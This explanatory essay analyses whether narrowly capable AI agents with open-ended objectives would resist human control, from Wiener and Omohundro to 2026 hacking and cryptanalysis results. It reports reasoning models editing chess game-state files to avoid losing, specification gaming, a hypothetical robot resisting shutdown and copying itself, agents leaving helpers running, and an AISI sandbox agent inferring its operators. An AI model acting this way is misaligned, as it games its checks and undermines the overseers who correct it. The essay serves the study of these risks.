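# Narrow AI capability and the risks of broad, open-ended objectives

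## Narrow skill, open-ended objectives and the argument that joins them

In artificial intelligence (AI), narrow capability means performance above the best humans in a restricted domain, without matching performance elsewhere. General capability means competence across most kinds of cognitive work, including unfamiliar tasks. Discussions of AI systems that escape human control often assume general capability, as Joseph Carlsmith observed in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A separate question is whether a narrowly capable system, given a broad objective that is hard to specify, would act in ways that defeat people's attempts to stop or correct it.

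### Skills, objectives and goals

The word "narrow" can describe two quite different kinds of AI system. One is a system like a chess engine, which beats every grandmaster and can do nothing else. The other includes the AI agents that people now use for hacking. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective. These agents run on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks but are much better at some than at others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called this ability "jagged". In February, the leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image. By December 2026, models are far better at their strongest tasks, settling open problems in mathematics and often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day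 or more, but their abilities are still uneven.

The relevant case is a system that is, for example, superhuman at breaking into computers but roughly ordinary at reading email or guessing what its owners will do next. Such a system is narrow by the definition above, though much broader than a chess engine. Carlsmith cautions that people who contrast "narrow AI" with artificial general intelligence tend to conflate what a system can already do with what it could learn to do.

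An AI system can have a bounded or an open-ended objective whether its skills are narrow or broad, which gives four combinations. A bounded objective has limits in time, scope and permitted means, and the system can complete it. With an open-ended objective, more time, resources or certainty would always be useful.

| | Bounded objective | Open-ended objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow skill** | A chess engine plays one timed game to win | An expert hacking agent has orders to keep a company secure indefinitely |
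| **General skill** | An office assistant drafts last quarter's accounts by Friday, from a fixed set of files | An AI manager runs a company with orders to maximise its revenue |

The same skill can serve a bounded or an open-ended objective. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), points out that a player who mainly wants to win the current game has no reason to stop and gather resources for getting better at chess. If the objective is instead to play as much good chess as possible, that reason for restraint disappears, even though the player is no stronger. Conversely, a hacking agent has a bounded job if it only has to test one server this afternoon and then write a report. Grace also imagines an AI that makes a company money for a while, then gathers enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.

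Giving a system a broad objective takes very little effort, since anyone can type an instruction such as "Keep the company secure." The 2025 paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes the usual arrangement, in which a person states an objective in ordinary language, a language model works out a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in.

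Those four words are only the specified objective, which is the instruction, reward or score that people give the system. The learned goal, which is what the trained system actually pursues, may differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a small experiment in which the two differed. Researchers rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key worked well. When the researchers then gave the agent more keys than boxes, it went on competently collecting keys that it had no use for.

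A countermeasure is anything people use to prevent, detect, stop or reverse unwanted behaviour by an AI system: a firewall, a log that somebody reads, an off switch, a backup. Loss of control is much worse than the failure of one of these. It is a state in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. (Lawmakers and researchers draw the boundaries of that term in different places, which makes it easy to cry wolf.)

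### A bottle factory and a chess robot

The worry about open-ended objectives began with machines that had narrow skills. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in May 1960. The best machines he discussed played checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their own programmer, though they were clumsy in the endgame. Wiener concluded that a machine need not exceed human intelligence to exceed people at a task, because it can be faster and more precise over a limited range.

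Wiener worried that because people correct a machine by watching what it does and reacting, they may notice a problem too late if it works faster than they can follow. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Similarly, a machine that learned from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that if people cannot usefully intervene once a machine has started, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

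Nothing in Wiener's factory resists its owner, who could halt it at any time if he knew he needed to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro added resistance to the argument in March 2008, when he told a conference in Memphis that even a chess-playing robot could do harm unless it was designed with great care. Without that care, he said, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

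Omohundro's argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his address, starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot built to play chess can't play once it is turned off, so by that goal almost nothing is worse than letting somebody turn it off. It would therefore have a reason to stay on even if no programmer gave it a survival instinct. Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly any goal, including chess, and a goal that mentions only chess gives no weight to whoever loses those resources. Omohundro later remarked in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic. The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), uses the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he did not claim that the outcome was inevitable.

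The example doesn't quite fit real chess engines. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers defined, so more computing power would never lead it to consider strategies in the outside world. That seems right for an actual engine, since its only options are legal moves and none of them can stop someone from unplugging it. But Omohundro had in mind a system that can already model the effects of its actions on the world and on itself. The objection also doesn't carry over to an agent that acts by running commands on a live computer network, because the process that keeps the agent running may well be on that network, along with the tools for ending it.

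### The argument in five steps

Wiener supplied a mismatch of purposes and an advantage in speed. Omohundro supplied the reason to resist. To get from there to a narrow expert that defeats its overseers, the argument needs five steps:

1. The system's skill confers power beyond its own domain.
2. Its objective is open-ended.
3. What the system pursues differs from what people want.
4. Resources and continued operation serve what it pursues.
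5. Its skill is enough to beat the countermeasures people have in place.

The security agent's skill gives it access to computers, and through them it could reach money, messages and machinery. The job of securing the company never ends, because new flaws and attackers keep appearing. The agent's instruction leaves out most of what the directors care about, such as staff being able to log in, and training may have given it a goal closer to "no recorded intrusions" than to the instruction itself. More computing power and wider access would help it pursue that goal, and it couldn't prevent intrusions if it were switched off. So if a technician tried to reduce its access, the agent would have a reason to get around the restriction, and could do so if it were more skilled than whoever built the restriction.

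The argument needs every step in that story to hold, and any of them can fail. If the directors had asked for a two-week audit, the agent would have much less use for next month's computing power. If its goal were exactly what the directors wanted, including that they can switch it off when they like, it would have no reason to resist being switched off.

The conclusion is also weaker than the one people usually argue about. The five steps end with the countermeasures failing, whereas Carlsmith's version has six premises and ends with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity. He gave that outcome a probability of about 5% by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in a note of May 2022. For a single company with good backups, failed countermeasures might mean a few hours of disruption. Whether the failure leads to a loss of control depends on what else people can still do.

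### Where general capability comes in

Whether a skill gives an AI system power outside its domain depends on which skill it is, and hardly at all on how broad the system's abilities are. Carlsmith sets his threshold at outperforming the best humans at tasks that grant significant power in today's world, which he deliberately places below artificial general intelligence. Omohundro's chess robot is a slightly flawed example here, because learning chess does not teach a machine to break into other machines.

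An open-ended objective doesn't require general capability either. People write the objective, and the system needs only enough language ability to take it as an instruction, which a chess engine lacks.

A system doesn't have to be clever to pursue something other than what people want. The key-collecting agent operated in a toy world, and Wiener's bottle factory was simpler still. General capability would not necessarily close the gap either. A system that understands people well should know what they meant, and Carlsmith agrees that this would help, but he thinks the hard part is getting the system to pursue an objective for its own sake, which is different from getting it to understand the objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) attributes the danger to objectives that judge a system by outcomes rather than by its actions. Those same objectives could lead it to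 do things people don't know how to do. The paper's result about capability is more hopeful, since constraining capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and still yields something valuable. Narrowness doesn't guarantee the right constraint, though, because a system that is bad at poetry but excellent at hacking is not limited in the skill that makes it dangerous.

The argument requires some breadth of capability at the step claiming that resources and continued operation serve the system's goal. The claim holds whatever the system knows, since a chess robot that is off can't play chess even if it can't represent that fact. The general thesis, that a few intermediate aims such as resources and survival serve very many final goals, is called instrumental convergence, and mathematicians have proved versions of it under stated assumptions. But for the claim to shape behaviour through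 planning, the system must be able to work it out. Carlsmith calls the ability it needs strategic awareness. Roughly, the system can predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and it uses those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, lacks this awareness because it models only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars probably lack it too.

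The standard there is "about as well as a person", well short of superhuman. An expert hacking agent built on a general-purpose model could plausibly meet it with its ordinary abilities, which is why the difference between a jagged system and a chess engine matters so much. Even then, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the step from "power would help to realise this goal" to "the agent will pursue power". A person may have plenty of uses for money and still not take it, out of regard for other people, fairness and the law. Whether a trained system would have comparable restraints depends partly on its learned goal.

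An AI's narrowness should help people most when the AI has to defeat their countermeasures, because people can choose countermeasures that require skills it lacks. An agent that gets past any login may be unable to stop a technician from pulling out a cable, or a bank clerk from phoning the customer to check. Each countermeasure that relies on a different skill adds to what a specialist must be able to do. However, Carlsmith notes that specialised systems, suitably coordinated, can act as one quite general agent, so assessing each system separately may understate what they can do together. Timing also matters, as Wiener argued. Pulling the cable works only if someone knows when to do it, and a narrow system can be very fast. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and is close to drowning when his master returns. Wiener thought the boy might have drowned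 if he had needed to look up the counter-spell himself.

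## Which narrow skills give power outside their own domain

Chess engines have been stronger than every human player for about two decades, and AlphaFold, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far faster than laboratories can measure them. Neither has threatened anybody. An AI system equally good at hacking might, and the difference has little to do with how hard hacking is. A skill gives a system power outside its own domain if three conditions hold:

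- The system's actions reach the world, directly or through people who act on what it produces.
- Its model of the world includes the people and machines that oversee it.
- It can turn its output into money, access or influence.

A chess engine meets none of these. AlphaFold comes closer, because its output is valuable and drug researchers act on it. But the program takes in a sequence of amino acids, returns the coordinates of a folded protein, and stops. Any power that comes from a good prediction goes to whoever uses it. (That person may have bad intentions, which is a real worry about biological AI tools, but it's a worry about misuse and doesn't involve a system getting around its overseers.)

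A system that isn't connected to anything can still affect the world through people who follow its advice. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. If its advice has never been wrong, nobody may want to risk their job by going against it, and the AI is then running the corporation in practice. Confinement also depends on the people in charge continuing to want it, and Sotala lists reasons why they might deliberately give an AI free use of a company's resources, including competitive pressure, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperate circumstances such as being near death.

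An AI agent may also learn some things about its overseers fairly easily. In an April 2026 experiment, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. The institute reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Identifying the operator would be a first step towards predicting what the operator will do, though it isn't enough by itself.

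### Skills that buy other skills

Carlsmith defines a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military or political strategy. A system can therefore qualify through hacking alone, even if it performs very poorly at the others. It can also consist of many smaller systems, as long as together they automate the task almost fully.

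Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise and that it covers some systems that might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. He also notes that the tasks that confer power can change dramatically with society and technology. Superhuman hacking skill, for example, would have conferred no power in 1900 because there were no computers to hack.

Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability doesn't specify what a system can affect directly. He allows that one that can only answer questions may still count as an agent, so a system could have advanced capability in his sense and still depend entirely on its readers to act.

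A skill becomes much more dangerous if an AI can use it to gain others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers", each of which would give an AI something it could use to gain more skills.

| Superpower | What it could bring |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A more intelligent version of the system, which could then acquire the other skills |
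| Strategising | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, including a gatekeeper who lets the system out |
| Hacking | Computing power, stolen money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance and other new tools |
| Economic productivity | Wealth, which buys hardware, services and influence |

An AI skilled at hacking could steal money and use it to hire people for tasks it does badly. One skilled at persuasion could instead talk someone into granting it access. Skill at chess gives almost no power outside the game. Bostrom was mostly concerned with an AI that had all six superpowers, and he suspected that building a machine with any one of them would require solving the problem of general AI. But he could imagine an exception, a specialised engineering AI that excelled at technology research and lacked skills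 in other areas.

Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, sets a lower threshold. He looks for crucial capabilities, those that would be enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe or gain the means to, whether or not it is superintelligent in every domain. He distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI completely dominate the world, from a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that wrecked civilisation and destroyed itself in the process would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. On this view, an AI that is expert in a single crucial field may need to acquire only a few other skills, or none.

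A system that tries to buy the skills it lacks may fail. Banks can freeze stolen money, and hired people can ask awkward questions. If a plan needs three such steps in a row and each has an even chance of working, the whole plan works one time in eight. But a system that can fail without anyone noticing can try again, so the odds depend heavily on how closely people are watching.

### Two ways for a machine to win at chess

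AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines, it won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero's input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids that record the current and recent positions of the pieces, along with details such as castling rights. A neural network assigns a probability to every possible move and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses those numbers to look ahead through possible continuations and choose a move.

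Carlsmith counts AlphaZero as an agentic planner because it chooses actions by using a model to predict where they lead. But its model, like AlphaGo's, covers only the game. In a lost position, AlphaZero can only look for the move with the best remaining chance, and none of the positions it examines includes an operator, a file or an off switch.

Language models can approach the same game quite differently. In a 2025 study, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, set several of them against the chess engine Stockfish. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), the models faced losing positions and could access the files that held the game state. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Three of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's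 R1, edited the game state or other files in a substantial fraction of trials instead of losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar workarounds only after an explicit hint that normal play would not succeed.

All of these models were far weaker at chess than AlphaZero, but they could run commands as well as make moves, and they had enough general knowledge to realise that the board was stored in a file. Giving AlphaZero the same file access would have changed nothing, because it cannot represent a file or choose an action that edits one.

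The study supports only part of the worry about narrow experts. The models understood the machine that ran the game, but the experiment didn't require them to understand any person, and a falsified win gave them nothing they could use outside the game. The design also forced a conflict between playing honestly and winning, so the results don't show how often models cheat when they could win honestly.

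Newer models behave similarly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers models from all the frontier AI companies. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the specified objective in a way its designers did not intend. The researchers found that reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains models by rewarding successful solutions, substantially increased it. Models also exploited flaws more often when they reasoned for longer, and the standard mitigations didn't fully eliminate the problem. But in most of the test environments, at least one model rarely used exploits, so a capable model doesn't have to behave this way.

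### Hacking in 2026

Hacking is directly useful in other domains because a successful hack produces access. The clearest recent measurements come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where testers can try out attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that the AI Security Institute had modelled on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has stronger security controls than the earlier one and no deliberately planted route in.

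Three OpenAI models attacked the Zero Energy cyber range without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the testing institute had not seen on its ranges before. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, so an attacker with that budget could succeed even with a much lower success rate than these models achieved.

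The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to block this sort of use in public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing security team matters most here because, without defenders who could notice an intrusion and respond, the test measured the models' understanding of machines but hardly measured their understanding of people. A simulation also could not show what the models would do with access to a real company, although in July 2026 agents with bounded hacking tasks did reach real systems outside their tests.

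Beating an unwatched network is also easier than outperforming the best human hackers, which Carlsmith's definition requires. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results on challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

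There is better evidence of work at the level of top experts in cryptography, the mathematics of protecting data. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message comes from its supposed sender. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica designed it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK.

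HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would have an attack, but they hadn't established whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that an attacker could find. Mythos found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

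The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who ran it came from theoretical computer science, did not specialise in lattices, and mostly advised the model on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The specialist knowledge therefore came almost entirely from the model and the published literature. A person still chose the target and decided what to do with the answer.

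Mathematics, which can seem as self-contained as chess, could give access to computers in this case only because engineers build security systems on the assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so breaking it gave no access to any system, but the same result against a widely used scheme could have let an attacker forge signatures.

Mythos also improved an attack on a form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but the attacker would need 2^105 chosen encryptions, which is completely impractical. The work is a substantial research advance that currently confers no power. Claude at first wouldn't engage with the problem because it considered any improvement impossible, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for genuinely new ideas, which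 suggests that a model can have expert skill without much ambition.

### How narrow an expert can be

The security agent in the running example is superhuman at hacking and roughly ordinary at everything else. That combination may be unusual among general-purpose models. A model that does well on one benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks used to compare models, tends to do well on others.

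Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Ninety-six model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two benchmarks rank the models identically. A single combined score accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one general factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both analyses used data from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so they aren't really independent. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier studies of other data that found average correlations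 of 0.56 and 0.73.

Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above the average model on a hacking test, which would put it in about the top 2%. If hacking scores correlate at 0.79 with scores on another test, the best guess for the model's other score is 0.79 × 2 = 1.58 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation around that guess is √(1 − 0.79²), or about 0.61. By this rough calculation, the model has about a 1 in 200 chance of being below average on the other test.

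That probably overstates the connection, because later models are better at nearly everything. Comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one would produce a strong correlation between skills even if they had nothing in common except improving over time. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu also cites an analysis of a different leaderboard in which adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. At 0.48, the chance that the expert hacker is below average elsewhere rises to about 1 in 7.

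Models may also be growing more specialised. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the general factor's share of the variation on four benchmarks peaked at 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, far too few to establish a trend. Zhu's larger sample still has one dominant factor, but it also contains some evidence of specialisation. Using several factors instead of one predicted a model's score on tests that imitate paid work slightly better, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best.

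For the security agent, these findings make it less likely that a model near the top in hacking is poor at planning, reading documents or following what its operators are doing. They don't show that it is superhuman at those things, because a correlation compares models with one another, not with people. The best model at two tasks could be far better than human experts at one and worse than a child at the other. Neither Zhu's benchmarks nor Krakauer's tested hacking or predicting what an overseer will do, so applying the results to those skills is an extrapolation.

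The leaderboards also leave out systems such as AlphaZero and AlphaFold, which can't take the tests. These systems show that engineers can build strictly narrow experts, and Eric Drexler's proposal to divide work among many specialised AI services relies partly on that. Hacking is poorly suited to such a narrow system. A chess position contains everything AlphaZero needs to choose a move, but someone attacking a company network has to read code and settings that other people wrote, guess how the administrators think, and notice when a guess was wrong. A system that can do all that has a fairly good model of the machines it attacks and the people who set them up, and the same abilities would help it understand its own overseers.

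## What makes an objective open-ended

The security agent has a reason to resist people only if its instruction to keep the company secure gives it an endless use for time, access or computing power. Hacking skill alone does not give it that reason. An objective can be broad in five ways, and two requests that a software team might make of the same agent differ in all five.

| | "Fix this bug" | "Keep this service reliable" |
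|---|---|---|
| **Horizon:** how far ahead consequences count | Until the fix is in place, perhaps this afternoon | For as long as the service runs |
| **Scope:** how much of the world it covers | One fault in one program | The servers, the network, the suppliers and everyone who changes the code |
| **Satisfaction:** whether anything completes it | The program gives the right answer | Nothing does, because the next outage could come tomorrow |
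| **Certainty:** how sure the system must be of success | The usual tests pass | No fixed level, and 99.99% is better than 99.9% |
| **Means:** what the system may do | Edit one file | Anything that prevents outages, unless someone lists exceptions |

A few extra words can widen the first request in any of these ways. "Make sure it never comes back" lengthens the horizon, and "fix any others like it" widens the scope. "Make the program as fast as you can" removes the finishing point. "Be absolutely certain" raises the standard of proof, and "do whatever it takes" lifts the limits on means. Colleagues can say these things to each other without trouble because everybody knows that "whatever it takes" doesn't include breaking into a supplier's computers.

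Satisfaction or certainty alone can make an objective open-ended, because each determines whether further effort ever stops being useful. A long horizon postpones the stopping point and makes slow preparations worthwhile. Scope and means determine how far the effort spreads and whom it affects. A program told to compute as many digits of pi as possible can never finish, but it is harmless if it may use only one computer. An agent with ten minutes and permission to do anything could cause a lot of damage, though it would have little reason to prepare for next year.

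### How far ahead an objective reaches

In reinforcement learning, designers usually set the horizon with a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor, written γ (gamma). A reward one step from now counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on. If an agent earns one unit of reward at every step forever, the total value is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1−γ).

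This total is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9, 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 steps at 0.999. Rewards count for less gradually as they get further away, and one at the horizon still counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

Small changes in the discount factor γ can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, but could spend 50 steps earning nothing while it builds tools that would double its reward at every later step. Carrying on as before is worth 1/(1−γ), and building the tools is worth 2γ⁵⁰/(1−γ). When γ is 0.9, building the tools is worth 0.1, compared with 10 for carrying on. At 0.99, building them is worth 121, compared with 100, and at 0.999 it is worth about 1,900, compared with 1,000. The agent's skill and the reward it earns for each piece of work are the same in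 all three cases.

A step can be any length of time, so 1,000 steps last under three hours if each is a ten-second command, but almost three years if each is a daily business decision. Someone who types "Keep the company secure" doesn't set a discount factor, so the horizon depends on how the system interprets the words and on what goals its training produced.

Grace doubts that many AI systems will have very long horizons. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so businesses may not pay much for AI that plans that far ahead, and it isn't clear that training a system on short-term goals would give it long-term ones. This is some reassurance about an AI planning for the distant future, but less about one on a company's network, where a horizon of a few months is long enough to make next week's access valuable.

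### A full cauldron and a million paperclips

An agent that keeps gaining from greater certainty may not stop, even if its task is specific and its horizon is short. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, told the magazine Nautilus that the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice illustrates the danger much better than the *Terminator* films. In the Disney film, the broom's job is to fill a cauldron, and it does that job far too well, without rebelling or developing a will of its own.

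Soares has also described the job as a score that is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Even after filling the cauldron, the broom can raise its expected score if it isn't certain the cauldron is full. Suppose it is only 99.9% sure, because the cauldron might leak or the broom's eyesight might be poor. Another bucket that raises the probability to 99.99% also raises the expected score, and flooding the floor doesn't lower it.

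In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. The AI would have no reason to make more than that, but a sensible reasoner would never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. It could therefore keep counting and inspecting the paperclips forever, and could use any amount of material and computing power to do so.

A calculation shows what both objectives lack. Suppose the probability of success after k checks is 1 − 10^(−k), so each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The last column subtracts a penalty of 0.001 for each check.

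| Checks | Probability of success | Gain from the latest check | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9959 |

An agent that maximizes only the probability of success never stops checking its work, because each check raises that probability. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, the agent stops after three, because a fourth would add only 0.0009. Even a penalty of one millionth per check would make it stop after six.

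But the electricity bill, a colleague's wasted afternoon and the flooded floor affect what an agent does only if somebody includes them in its objective. If the objective penalizes only the agent's own computing time, the agent would even have a reason to run its checks on someone else's machine.

Current coding agents mostly don't behave like the broom. They fix the bug, run the tests and report back, often after less checking than their users would like. The calculation applies to an agent that maximises a probability, and people disagree about whether useful agents will do that.

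### Agents that settle for good enough

One remedy is to build an agent that stops when its results are good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers a satisficer that scores one point for each paperclip it makes and has a target expected score of 9. It reaches that target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. It has no reason to turn the whole universe into paperclips or to keep recounting the ten it made.

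Armstrong argues that a satisficer could easily turn itself into a maximiser, which always chooses the action with the highest expected score. If a maximiser took over the satisficer's decisions, the expected score would be at least as high, because a satisficer sometimes settles for less. So if the satisficer has any plan that reaches its target, creating a maximiser and letting it choose the plan would also reach the target. For an agent that can edit its own code, this may also be easier, since the maximiser then has to work out the details.

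A reader of Armstrong's essay gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally the Satisficer, who needs an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she can get 10 by turning that offer down. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. If she first rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will hold out for the 10, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

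The argument assumes that the agent can rewrite itself or build a successor, and that no well-designed rule prevents this. It also assumes that the agent's satisfaction depends only on its expected score, not on effort or side effects. Even under these assumptions, the title is too strong for most cases. A satisficer that can meet its target in an ordinary way has no reason either to prefer becoming a maximiser or to avoid it. Its choice depends on how its designers made it choose between two plans that are both good enough, which Armstrong's definition doesn't specify.

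Other readers objected to the way Armstrong defines the target. An agent that needs an expected 9 paperclips would accept a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 of them, because the average is 10. If its score instead stopped rising at 9 paperclips, it would reject the gamble and simply make 9. But as Armstrong replied, an agent with a capped score is still a maximiser. It could always raise the probability that it really has 9 paperclips, so it is back to endless checking. (Researchers have proposed other designs, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the better plans.)

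Today's language-model agents usually can't rewrite themselves, but many can start other agents and write their instructions. One of Armstrong's readers thought building helpers was a more realistic problem than self-rewriting, because an agent can often reach a modest target simply by building a helper that gathers resources, and the helper may continue after the target is reached. A security agent might stop work at a sensible point but leave a dozen helpers running with instructions to find every weakness they can.

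### Useful agents that aren't maximisers

Grace objects to a more basic assumption, that a useful goal-directed system must be anything like a maximiser. She describes systems that make some outcome more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. For example, a robot might tidy a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house it was built for, but it would not tend to find strange new ways to tidy it, and nothing in its design would push it to become more consistent.

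Grace's idea also applies to more sophisticated systems. An AI might help make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a good manager would. It wouldn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers built it to follow a different pattern of behaviour. Customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Customers also have a reason to avoid maximisers if maximisers cause trouble whenever their goals are slightly wrong.

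The usual reply is that competition rewards companies for delegating more. As Grace explains, without a goal-directed system, a person has to look at the objective, decide what needs doing and ask for each piece of work. A company that also delegates those decisions saves that person's time, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Grace concedes that the market would probably produce more agency than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm. But she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency.

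The reply shows that companies have reasons to give agents longer and broader jobs, but not that an agent with a broad job will be a maximiser. A human manager can run a whole division without trying to control everything that affects it. But Grace's tidying robot is a poor model for the security agent. People pay expert hackers to find routes that nobody thought of, and a system of fixed rules wouldn't find them. The agent's owners would need it to search for flaws inventively while always interpreting its own permissions in the conventional way.

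People have delegated more work to AI, but so far not the top-level decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, on increasingly complex tasks. By September 2026 the agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

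### Agents' tasks in 2025 and 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of the tasks that agents can do. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years.

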